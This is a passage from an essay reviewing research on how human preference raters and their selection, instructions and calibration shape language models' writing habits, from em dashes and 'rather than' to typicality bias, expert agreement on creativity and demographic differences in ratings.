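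Juzek and Ward leave open whether the recruits' background or the task produced the preference. Age could matter, since trainers tend to be young and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. The task could also matter, since a person skimming two abstracts on an unfamiliar medical subject may take "underscores" as a sign of competent writing, wherever they grew up. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs to groups from several countries, matched for age, and varying how much time and expertise the readers have. Until someone runs it, the African-English explanation can't be stated confidently, because hurried reading might explain the preference instead of trainers' culture.

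### Dashes and "rather than"

Trainers might also pass on habits of punctuation and formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) links the em dash to Markdown, a way of marking headings, lists and bold text with symbols such as hyphens and asterisks. The paper combines useful measurements with a much more speculative history.

Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics, first with no restrictions and then with an instruction to write plain prose without Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the headings and lists, but its effect on dashes varied widely. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10.6 dashes per thousand words to 9.1, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Two Llama models used no dashes either way. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 dashes per thousand words and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range.

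Freeburg conjectures that models learn from Markdown-heavy web pages to join units of text with dashes, and that technically minded trainers then reward the result because it looks precise and organised. Freeburg has no data on what trainers preferred. In the one comparison of a base model with its trained version, training reduced the number of dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four in about 8,000 words, and the trained version used none in about 9,000. This doesn't refute the theory, because training can suppress a habit as well as strengthen it, but Freeburg concedes that a theory compatible with either result is hard to test. Rival explanations include the many dashes in digitised nineteenth-century books. Still, the differences between companies' models suggest that later training matters a lot.

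The evidence about trainers' votes is better for another habit, the phrase "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the phrase was about seven times as common in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. They also found that raters tended to favour answers containing it in four public sets of preference data, two rated by humans and two by AI models. Open reward models tended to favour these answers too.

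Even so, a measurable preference in the data evidently doesn't guarantee a habit in the model. The phrase became no more common over the successive training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. Recent commercial models used it heavily, but their preference data is private.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest a reason such habits survive even though readers find them irritating. A trainer judges one answer at a time, and a single "rather than" can make a claim look careful. Readers get annoyed when they meet the phrase for the tenth time, which a trainer comparing two short answers never does. The same would be true of a poem that ends in silence or a story with a lighthouse. Each could deserve the trainer's vote, and only someone who read a hundred of them would notice the sameness.

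### A liking for the familiar

The habits described so far involve particular words and punctuation marks. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that trainers also have a general preference for text that feels familiar, which it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to trust sentences that are easy to process.

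To test whether raters favour familiar text, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. They measured familiarity by the probability a base model assigned to each answer. The more probable answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness, and the pattern held with two different base models. Probable text may also be clearer, so some of this preference could be good judgement.

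If the reward includes a bonus for familiarity, the mathematics changes in an important way. Call the strength of the bonus α (alpha). The formula then becomes:

> new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 2. When the old model told one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, the new model is four times as likely to tell it. A joke told ten times as often becomes a hundred times as likely. Familiarity breaks ties, so it matters most in creative work, where many answers are about equally good. In an illustration from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same one, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

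The study estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, well above common values of β. But it measured familiarity as an average per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. The estimates therefore can't go directly into the formula, and the evidence for the effect's direction is stronger than the evidence for its size.

This bias would be hard to remove by collecting more votes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that perfectly measures people's preferences will also measure their liking for conventional writing. The paper also finds that sameness isn't inevitable, since models trained on sample answers were sometimes less varied than their targets and sometimes more varied, depending on the model and the data.

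After training, a model can still produce less familiar answers, such as the other coffee jokes, but it rarely does so in response to an ordinary request. *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for five responses at once, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, these responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from plain requests, and the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

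### How one remark becomes a rule

In a conversation, a single comment can start a habit. Suppose a poet complains that the last line of one draft explains too much. The model summarizes this as "end on an image and never explain" and carries the summary forward, as in the Hebrew workshop, so every later poem ends on an image. In preference training, her choice would have been one among thousands and would have barely changed the reward.

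The drafts may reinforce the rule, since each poem that follows it stays in the conversation as an example for the next. Mahapatra proposes a similar effect within a single text, where one heading or numbered item makes another more likely until the whole answer is a list. It seems reasonable to expect the same across a long series of poems, but the study didn't test that.

Revision can also add habits that nobody asked for. Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write research papers and then revise them in response to a critical review of the methods and evidence. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol revised its papers, it used "rather than" slightly less often, but its use of the related pattern "X, not Y" rose from about 1.2 to 1.8 per thousand words in one set and from 1.4 to 1.9 in another. The reviewer hadn't asked for more contrasts. A trainer who sends a poem back five times to fix its metaphors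 may get more of the model's own style with each revision.

A coach does have one advantage over someone voting on pairs, because she reads the poems one after another. She can notice that the last eight all end on an image and delete the rule that caused it. Habits in the weights are harder to correct. When Freeburg explicitly told GPT-4.1 not to use em dashes, it still produced nearly four per thousand words.

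## How are trainers chosen, instructed and checked?

Before trainers start comparing drafts, the people hiring them decide who is suitable and explain what a good answer looks like. Often they also check the trainers' practice answers against a key. Any of these steps can affect which drafts trainers pick, so what looks like a trainer's own taste may partly reflect the preferences of the people who hired her.

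### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI's InstructGPT project dates from 2022, but few companies have described their trainers so fully since. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues screened the candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers measured how often these judgements matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers graded out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing grade of 6.

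A test like this removes people who click at random, but it can also remove careful readers whose preferences differ from the researchers'. That hardly matters when the question is whether a passage contains a slur. It matters more for creative work, and almost half the requests in the comparison data asked for new text, such as a story, an advertisement or an email.

The contractors then worked from written instructions, which the researchers kept revising, and asked about difficult cases in a shared chat room. One instruction addressed a cultural assumption by warning that "football" shouldn't mean American football. Another, for borderline cases in the final evaluation, told contractors to ask which answer they would rather get from a helpful customer assistant. That test is sensible for a polite email, but for a story about a wise frog, one of the examples in the instructions, it probably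 favours something clear, friendly and inoffensive.

OpenAI had contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor following the instructions could therefore choose an answer during labelling and reject the same answer during evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility about what can be known, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged. For example, when someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. They didn't test their suspicion by training a second model without that instruction.

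Some evidence also suggests that the screening mattered less than one might fear. OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test, and used none of their judgements for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did, and its members agreed with one another in 77% of comparisons, against 73% for the screened group.

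But this was an easy test. GPT-3 often failed to do what the request asked, so two groups with opposite tastes in frog stories could still both prefer a model that wrote one. The second group presumably worked from the same instructions too, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the instructions did. In a more sensitive test, the researchers trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors and had them predict the choices of the rest. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. The gap suggests that some, but not much, of what the models learned was particular to those contractors.

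### A few people, many judgements

The number of trainers in a project can be misleading, because some do much more of the work than others. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers in which researchers used human feedback to steer large language models. Most of the projects employed fewer than 100 people. In one of Anthropic's 2022 projects, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. In OpenAI's WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web, five people supplied half of it.

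Anthropic later published about 160,000 comparisons from its project. If the 20 workers made 80% of these, each made about 6,400 on average. If one of them liked warm endings, that preference could affect the data more than the combined tastes of dozens of occasional workers.

Ranking several answers at once can further amplify a contractor's taste. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs. If a contractor who dislikes rhyme ranks four rhymed poems below five unrhymed ones, 20 of the 36 pairs reflect her dislike.

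Anthropic chose its 2022 workers quite differently from OpenAI. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), it recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the workers who produced the most. It didn't filter them by agreement, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This left more room for individual judgement. Choosing the most productive workers probably helped to concentrate the work among so few people.

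Neither team closely resembled the people who would use the models. Both were highly educated. All of Anthropic's workers were in the United States, 68% were white, and about 80% were 45 or younger. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups among them were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. An explanation of a model's style based on "American trainers" or "Asian trainers" would therefore find support in only one of the two projects.

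Such an argument is hard even to begin for newer models, because companies have published little about their trainers. Chalkidis searched the documents that five companies had published with their models up to August 2025. OpenAI gave no further information about hiring or preparing trainers after InstructGPT. Anthropic said that several outside platforms engage and manage the workers who pick preferred answers for Claude 3 and Claude 4. Google said it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in certain data projects, but it isn't clear whether these included preference data. Earlier, Kirk and colleagues found solid documentation of the workforce in only nine of the 50 papers they reviewed.

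### Writers who take the work

Trainers' own accounts can fill some of the gap. RightsTech's *Hollywood Workers Are Training AI Models as Job Prospects Grow Slim* (2026) describes film and television workers taking on AI training as their usual jobs disappear, three years after fear of the same technology helped motivate the writers' and actors' strikes. Priyadarshini's *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (2026) reports that these workers include writers, editors and executives, and that the pay is unstable and the work chaotic.

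The screenwriter Fowler (2026), in *I Work in Hollywood*, calls AI training work "the new waiting tables". She did 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. Each contract probably came with its own instructions, so she would have had to learn and then drop many definitions of a good answer. When trainers work to changing instructions like these, hiring an experienced screenwriter doesn't guarantee that a screenwriter's judgement shapes the model.

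The four freelance journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* had very different experiences. Companies advertise for people who can check the "accuracy, clarity, and natural flow" of a chatbot's answers or write highly creative original content, and some look specifically for professional writers. Khaleda Khan did use these skills during her six months at xAI, where she worked on the chatbot Grok. She corrected unnatural phrasing and tone, traced how the model had arrived at false statements, and worked on its Hindi and Urdu. The person who hired her had been a reporter, and Khan found more people from the humanities at xAI than from technology.

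Darius Osborne labelled AI-generated videos and other material for Meta and felt he wasn't using any journalism skills. Bisma Farooq mostly did technical labelling through the contractor Invisible Technologies. She was paid by the task and competed with others for assignments. Paying by the task rewards speed, which would matter a good deal if hurried readers are the ones who mistake "underscores" for a sign of competence.

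Trainers also differ in how much they know about the text's purpose. Khan knew which product she was improving and that its stated goal was to be "maximally truth-seeking". OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors couldn't see where an answer would be used, and had to infer what the user wanted from the request. Someone who compares two coffee poems without knowing whether they are for a café menu or a literary magazine has to guess, and her guess will depend on her cultural assumptions about what poems are normally for.

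### Rankings, edits, model answers and rubrics

The form of the feedback affects how much of a trainer's taste and wording passes into the model. A ranking doesn't show the trainer's reasons, but in Anthropic's 2022 project, workers could also edit one of the model's responses. If the poet replaces "a soothing friend" with "a bitter mouthful", a developer can see what bothered her, but the record now also contains her own phrase.

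When a trainer writes a complete poem as an example for the model to imitate, she may intend only to demonstrate a consistent metaphor. But the model can also learn from the poem's subject, length and punctuation, the time of day when someone drinks coffee in it, and everything else she did out of habit.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. The poet might give three points for consistent metaphors, two for naming something the coffee does, and two for avoiding rhyme. Developers can then have a second model apply her list to thousands of poems. OpenAI's contractors used a simple forerunner of the rubric, ticking boxes to mark whether an answer broke an instruction or expressed a moral judgement.

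Rubrics let colleagues see and remove a trainer's personal preferences before they affect grading. If a poet writes a rubric that includes "no rhyme, two points", a colleague can delete that line. If nobody does, the grading model will penalise every rhymed poem, including those the poet would have liked. And if the poet never thought to include a line about dawn, the grading model's own assumptions will determine how it scores mentions of dawn.

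Bettina Blass, the fourth journalist, did something similar with written rules. For a year and a half she taught a German start-up's tool to turn press releases and police alerts into news articles. She taught it the inverted pyramid, in which the most important facts come first, and told the Reuters Institute that journalism is "always" written that way. That structure suits police alerts, but a magazine writer might save the main point for the end, so it would be a poor rule for journalism in general. Because the rule is written down, her successors can at least find it and change it.

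### What calibration removes

Companies often try to make trainers' verdicts more consistent with one another, a process known as calibration. They discuss examples, clarify the instructions, and correct or drop trainers who depart from the standard. To check whether this is working, they commonly compare trainers' verdicts with one another and with "gold" answers that the designers supplied.

Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct the second comparison for luck:

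> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. If OpenAI's contractors would have agreed half the time by chance, their 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.46.

Neither measure can distinguish a careless trainer from one with a different but defensible taste. In a hypothetical group of 100 trainers comparing a rhymed coffee poem with an unrhymed one, 90 read both carefully, of whom 60 prefer the unrhymed poem and 30 the rhymed one. The other ten click at random. Two trainers picked at random will agree about 54.5% of the time. Removing the ten careless trainers raises that only to 55.6%, while telling everybody that unrhymed poems are better could raise it to 100%.

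The second change greatly improves the agreement score, but it also removes the preference of 30 attentive readers. Checking trainers against a gold answer would do the same if the designers had marked the unrhymed poem as correct. All 30 would fail, along with about five of the careless clickers, while the other five would pass by luck. A longer test would catch nearly all the clickers, but the 30 would still fail if the added questions were also about rhyme.

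Calibration is still useful where trainers should reach the same answer, such as when checking facts or looking for a metaphor that breaks down halfway through. But it works less well in practice than in this example. Kirk and colleagues found that several projects had low agreement despite very detailed guidelines. They recommend that researchers state whether they want trainers to apply a single standard or give their own opinions, because low agreement is a problem in the first case but may be what the researchers want in the second.

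High agreement among trainers could also hide a bias caused by their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that trainers under prolonged psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of all judgements came from people under such strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, an even split would become 53 to 47. Adding more trainers from the same workplace wouldn't correct this. At a β of 0.1, ideal preference training would then multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

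These figures are only illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and nobody has shown that strain changes how trainers rank answers. Companies that keep records of shifts and assignments could check whether it does.

### What is the trainer there to do?

Whether a trainer's disagreement is a mistake depends on her role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers often confuse. Trainers may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide on behalf of the people they represent, even if the designers disagree.

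| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good trainer | Predicts what the designers would choose | Knows the subject, or belongs to a representative sample if the question is what people think | Belongs to a random or representative group |
| A suitable question | Which answer best fits company policy? | Is this true? Would most people find it offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
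| A suitable check | Gold answers, or agreement between trainers | Agreement, but only when there is a fact to find | A fair selection, with no expectation of agreement |
| What disagreement means | Somebody has made a mistake | A mistake about a fact, or information about a divided community | A dispute to settle fairly, perhaps by majority |

InstructGPT mixed the first two approaches. OpenAI wanted contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which suggests it saw them as evidence of what people prefer. But it selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, which suggests it also saw them as an extension of those researchers. A candidate who knew that her community would dislike an answer might have scored worse for saying so if the researchers liked it.

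Expert trainers can face the same conflict. A company that hires a poet for her judgement and then drops her for missing the gold answers pays for an independent view, then treats it as a failure to reproduce the company's own. It would do better to re-examine the gold answers when she disagrees with them. The problem hardly arose in the Hebrew workshop, because Tohar and Leshem designed the project and gave the feedback themselves.

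Authority is the most demanding role, and paid trainers probably don't often have it. A few prolific workers aren't representative, however freely they may interpret their instructions. One objection is that people who answer to a company can't have authority over its product. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then accept their decisions. A company could do the same in principle, but an agency usually has legal protection, and a contractor whose work ends after six months has very little.

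Coyne recommends dividing the task into separate questions and choosing the trainers' role to suit each one. For the coffee poem, a developer could ask several poets whether the metaphor of the friend and the fog holds together, and treat agreement among them as a good sign. It could ask a broad sample of readers whether the poem should rhyme, and keep the percentages instead of declaring a winner. It can decide for itself whether its product may swear, and ask trainers to apply that decision. None of these questions covers the assumption that people drink coffee at dawn. To catch it, the developer would first need a trainer who finds the hour odd and a form with space for her to mention it.

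## Do expert readers agree on what good writing is?

Studies so far suggest that trained readers agree with one another moderately well, and usually better than untrained readers do. But the trained readers in these studies often had similar backgrounds, so experts with other backgrounds might judge differently. This matters when a developer asks several poets whether a metaphor works. A few poets can stand in for the rest only if poets mostly agree about poems. Otherwise, the choice of poets partly decides how the model will write.

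### Agreement as a measure of quality

Psychologists who study creativity have relied on expert agreement for decades. In 1982 Teresa Amabile set out the Consensual Assessment Technique, which avoids the problem of defining creativity. She proposed that a product, such as a poem or a collage, is creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is.

In *Consensual Assessment*, Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) say that judges should work alone, see the pieces in different random orders, and rate them against one another rather than against the greatest works in the field, beside which most would look poor. Researchers give the judges no criteria or training, because judges who had learned a researcher's standard might agree for that reason alone. Companies that calibrate their trainers, by contrast, teach them a shared standard.

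The researchers then calculate how reliable the panel's average rating is:

> reliability = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means one does not help predict the other. Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 or more. Hennessey and colleagues treat reliability in this method as equivalent to validity "by definition", so a poem is highly creative if suitable judges agree that it is.

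Adding judges makes the threshold easier to reach, because it raises the reliability of their average rating even if they agree no better than before. With ten judges, an average correlation of 0.2 between pairs of judges is enough. A panel's average can therefore be reliable even though any two of its members often disagree. A company that hires only one of those ten poets gets a less reliable judgement than the panel's average.

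### Ten poets and a hundred students

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known test of the method on poetry. The researchers asked 205 students to spend about ten minutes writing a haiku on a science-fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity.

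The poets' ratings had a reliability of 0.83 and the students' 0.94, but the students' figure was higher only because there were so many of them. For a panel of ten students, it would be about 0.58. These reliabilities imply an average correlation of about 0.33 between two poets' ratings and 0.12 between two students'. The poets clearly agreed more, but replacing one poet with another would still have changed the ratings a good deal.

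The poets' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with the students' average ratings. Both averages were reliable, so random noise can't explain much of the low correlation. As a group, the students had consistent tastes, but these mostly differed from the poets' tastes. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that students can't replace poets as judges of creativity, though they added that ordinary viewers may be better than critics at predicting a film's box office.

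Expertise may matter more in judging poetry than in most other fields. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a critical review of the consensual assessment technique, reports that novices and experts agree more about short stories than about poems. In one study, novices' and experts' ratings of films correlated very highly. In another, three experts on fashion illustration agreed with one another no better than three novices did.

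### Two schools of taste

All ten of Kaufman's poets had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. The reliability figure can't show whether they agreed because they recognised the same merits in the haiku or because the workshop had taught them the same taste.

In a made-up example, ten free-verse poets and ten poets who write in strict forms rate the same coffee poems. The correlation between any two judges' ratings is 0.5 if they belong to the same school and zero if they don't, because poets in the two schools care about unrelated things.

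| Panel | Average correlation between judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten free-verse poets | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Ten formal poets | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Five of each | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Each school's panel appears highly reliable, and by Amabile's definition each has identified the creative poems. Yet the two panels' average ratings are unrelated. Even the mixed panel passes the 0.70 reliability threshold, because 20 of its 45 pairs of judges come from the same school. A researcher who checked only the reliability would not notice that the panel was split. If the schools had opposite tastes instead of unrelated ones, the mixed panel would fail.

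Hennessey and colleagues would probably accept that both panels are right, because they describe all judgements of creativity as "bounded by time and place". That position is coherent, but it means a developer can use agreement to find out what a school likes without establishing that a model ought to learn it.

Agreement within a culture does not show that readers from different cultures would agree. In one study, teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea rated collages and stories by local children, and agreed well within each country. Because no two groups judged the same work, the study could not test whether a Saudi teacher and a Korean teacher would rank the same stories alike.

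People can also learn to agree quickly. In another study, non-experts looked at 16 drawings and the ratings experts had given them. Their ratings of new drawings then correlated with the experts' at 0.91 on average. The 16 examples were evidently enough to teach them the panel's standard, though unlikely to have given them an artist's expertise.

### Who prefers AI stories?

Differences between kinds of reader might explain why some studies find that people prefer AI stories and others find that they prefer human ones. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tested this idea on five existing datasets with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students favoured the AI texts 57.6% of the time and literature students 23.0%. Critics and other literary professionals favoured them 13.1% of the time in one dataset and 2.2% in another.

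Expertise may not explain the differences between these percentages, because each group of readers judged different texts. The business students compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers. One group of experts compared stories by early chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. The other compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, whom the business students might also have preferred.

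Marco and colleagues also measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone, and trained a separate program for each reader to predict that reader's choices from them. They then grouped readers by the features that best predicted their choices and found two groups. The first, mostly lay people, seemed to respond to elaborate but readable sentences. The second, mostly experts, responded more to variety of theme, rhythm and feeling.

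The profiles have a similar weakness to the percentages. A feature can predict choices only if the texts differ in it, so people who read the same dataset may end up in the same group whatever their expertise. The literature students provide better evidence, because they judged stories from a single dataset and still divided between the two profiles. But there were only ten students, and each judged about 13 stories. Marco and colleagues also acknowledge that people grouped as "experts" may differ in training, taste or ideology.

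*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a later experiment in which expert and general readers judged the same texts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In a second round, the AI passages came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further, each on the books of a single author, for 30 of the 50 authors.

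The table shows the results for writing quality, with kappa measuring agreement among readers. The first-round percentages are converted from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Chose the AI, first round | Kappa | Chose the AI, second round | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |

In the first round, the MFA writers and the general readers had opposite preferences about the same kind of passage. If a company had hired the MFA writers as trainers, they would have pushed its model away from its usual prose, whereas the general readers would have reinforced it. The general readers hardly agreed with each other about individual passages, but preference training could still amplify their overall tendency to prefer the AI's writing.

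The second round shows that the experts' preference for human prose was not fixed, and that they objected partly to features that further training can remove. Before the extra training, passages that an AI detector rated as more likely to be AI-written did worse with MFA readers, and clichés and similar features accounted for about 16% of that effect. After the training, those features accounted for almost none of it.

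*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same contest, with a smaller group of 131 lay judges, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The second paper adds that the experts were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States, and came from leading writing programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. It also cites the critic Mark McGurl's history of such programmes, in which the slogan "Show, don't tell" gave way to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Writers who trained in 1950 might have agreed with one another just as much while preferring different passages.

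### How much taste can a reward model learn?

After a company chooses its experts, a reward model has to learn their preferences from examples. *Beyond Correctness* compared models on WritingPreferenceBench, its set of paired texts. The best reasoning model matched the annotators 81.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for ordinary reward models. According to the paper, this gap suggests that judging taste requires explicit reasoning.

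That comparison exaggerates the gap. The lower figure is an average over four models and both languages, while the higher one is a single model's score in English. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% across both languages. General chatbots that reasoned did no better as judges than those that didn't, and OpenAI's o3 matched the annotators on only 48.1% of the English pairs. The published table also gives two of the ordinary models the same English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the 52.7% figure may be slightly off.

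The reward models were tested against the judgments of four annotators for the English texts and seven for the Chinese ones. The annotators had eight hours of training, which included discussing their disagreements over 50 practice examples. A pair needed only two votes out of three to be included, so the third annotator may have preferred the other text. On pairs where that happened, one of the three annotators picked at random would match the official answer only two times out of three. A reward model that scores 65% on such pairs does about as well as one of the people it is meant to imitate.

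Ordinary reward models can learn a good deal of taste from the right examples. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained one on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt and readers vote. It predicted the more popular of two newer stories 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best chatbot without such training. Adding written reasoning to a similar reward model lowered its accuracy to 72%, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *Beyond Correctness*.

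But the preferences the reward model learned from Reddit didn't transfer well to other readers. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 online workers compared these, they chose the story the reward model had ranked best only 56.4% of the time. The workers may have had different tastes from Reddit voters, who often rewarded a twist or a joke. The reward model may also have been less accurate on AI stories than on the human stories it was trained on. Either way, the 78% figure measures how well the model predicts one forum's preferences about one kind of story.

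Some experts may also be much easier to imitate than others. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 predict the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. Without any examples, the model exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Training on a few of the second expert's scores raised that to 29%. Across several versions of the model, predictions of technical soundness were right about 36% of the time and predictions of innovativeness about 4%. Originality seems at least as likely to be hard to predict in poetry. A company that picked the expert whose scores its model already matched might mistake similarity to the model for good judgment.

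### Are the ratings preferences at all?

All these studies assume that a reader who picks a text prefers it, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, making up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In one set of chatbot ratings, the same person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

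Less extreme contradictions were common in the same dataset. When a person rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once, their scores differed by at least 15 points in about a fifth of cases. Some of these people may have had a weak preference that depended on what they noticed. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

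In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards leniency.

Another possible explanation is that a consistency test partly selects for severity, because someone who gives nearly every request a 95 is unlikely to contradict herself. Removing the inconsistent raters could then discard moderate views along with careless answers.

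The 18.6% figure isn't directly about writing, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But two competent poems about coffee are much closer in quality. If a poet chooses the rhymed one today and the unrhymed one a month later, a reward model trained on the first choice may reflect her mood that day rather than a lasting preference.

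### Do reasons make expert judgements steadier?

One reply is that this problem mainly affects people who rate quickly. An expert who can say why she prefers a poem presumably does prefer it, and should reach the same verdict next time for the same reasons. The MFA readers' higher agreement with each other fits this view, but it doesn't show that each reader would be consistent over time.

Lin and colleagues tested consistency over time by asking experts to rescore some of the business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The rest differed by only one point, which could leave the experts' ranking of the proposals unchanged. The published percentages are also consistent with a sample of as few as eight scores.

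The same study casts some doubt on the value of experts' stated reasons. When the researchers adjusted Llama using each expert's background and stated criteria, its predictions were less accurate for seven of the nine experts than when they used background alone. This was still true for seven experts when the researchers also added explanations of particular scores. The experts may not know exactly how they judge, or their criteria may have changed, since they wrote them down after the original scoring. But the researchers used a fairly small model and an editing method usually used to correct facts, which may explain the result instead.

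In the writing contest, Chakrabarty and Dhillon required both experts and lay judges to explain each choice in two to five sentences. The experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax, while the lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity. Having to give reasons therefore didn't lead lay judges to the experts' verdicts. When the researchers later told the experts that they had often preferred AI passages, many lost confidence in their own judgement, and some questioned the criteria they had used. Their reaction suggests that detailed reasons can rest on less settled standards than they seem to. It doesn't prove that their original choices were unstable, because they were responding to news about who wrote the passages, not rereading them.

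Reasons are still useful because other people can check them. If a poet objects that a friend does not lift fog, another poet can look at the line and agree or disagree. A developer could test fairly cheaply whether writing down their reasons also makes poets more consistent. It could show a group of poets the same pairs of poems twice, a few months apart and in reversed order, and ask only half of them to explain their choices.

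## Do models trained by different groups behave differently?

If MFA-trained writers and general readers want opposite things from a passage, a company might get different models depending on which group it hires and how much of their disagreement remains after training. The clearest test would be to start from one model, keep the texts and training method fixed, and change only the trainers. Few researchers have come close to doing this, and their experiments concern chatbot replies, not poems or stories.

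### The same replies, different raters

The most thorough attempt is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies on five scales, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The replies answered questions related to gender, including some hostile questions, such as why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety training wrote the replies, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, sensitive, or emotionally aware (recognising and considering the user's feelings).

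Men found the replies less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more so than White participants did. The paper's abstract puts these gaps at 18%, 27.9% and 44%, which sounds like a difference in scores, but the figures describe odds. If half the women called a reply toxic, about 45% of the men would be expected to. Where half the liberals found a reply emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and where half the White participants did, about 59% of Black participants would. (The 27.9% actually belongs to the sensitivity scale. The results table gives 27.1% for emotional awareness, so the slip hardly matters.)

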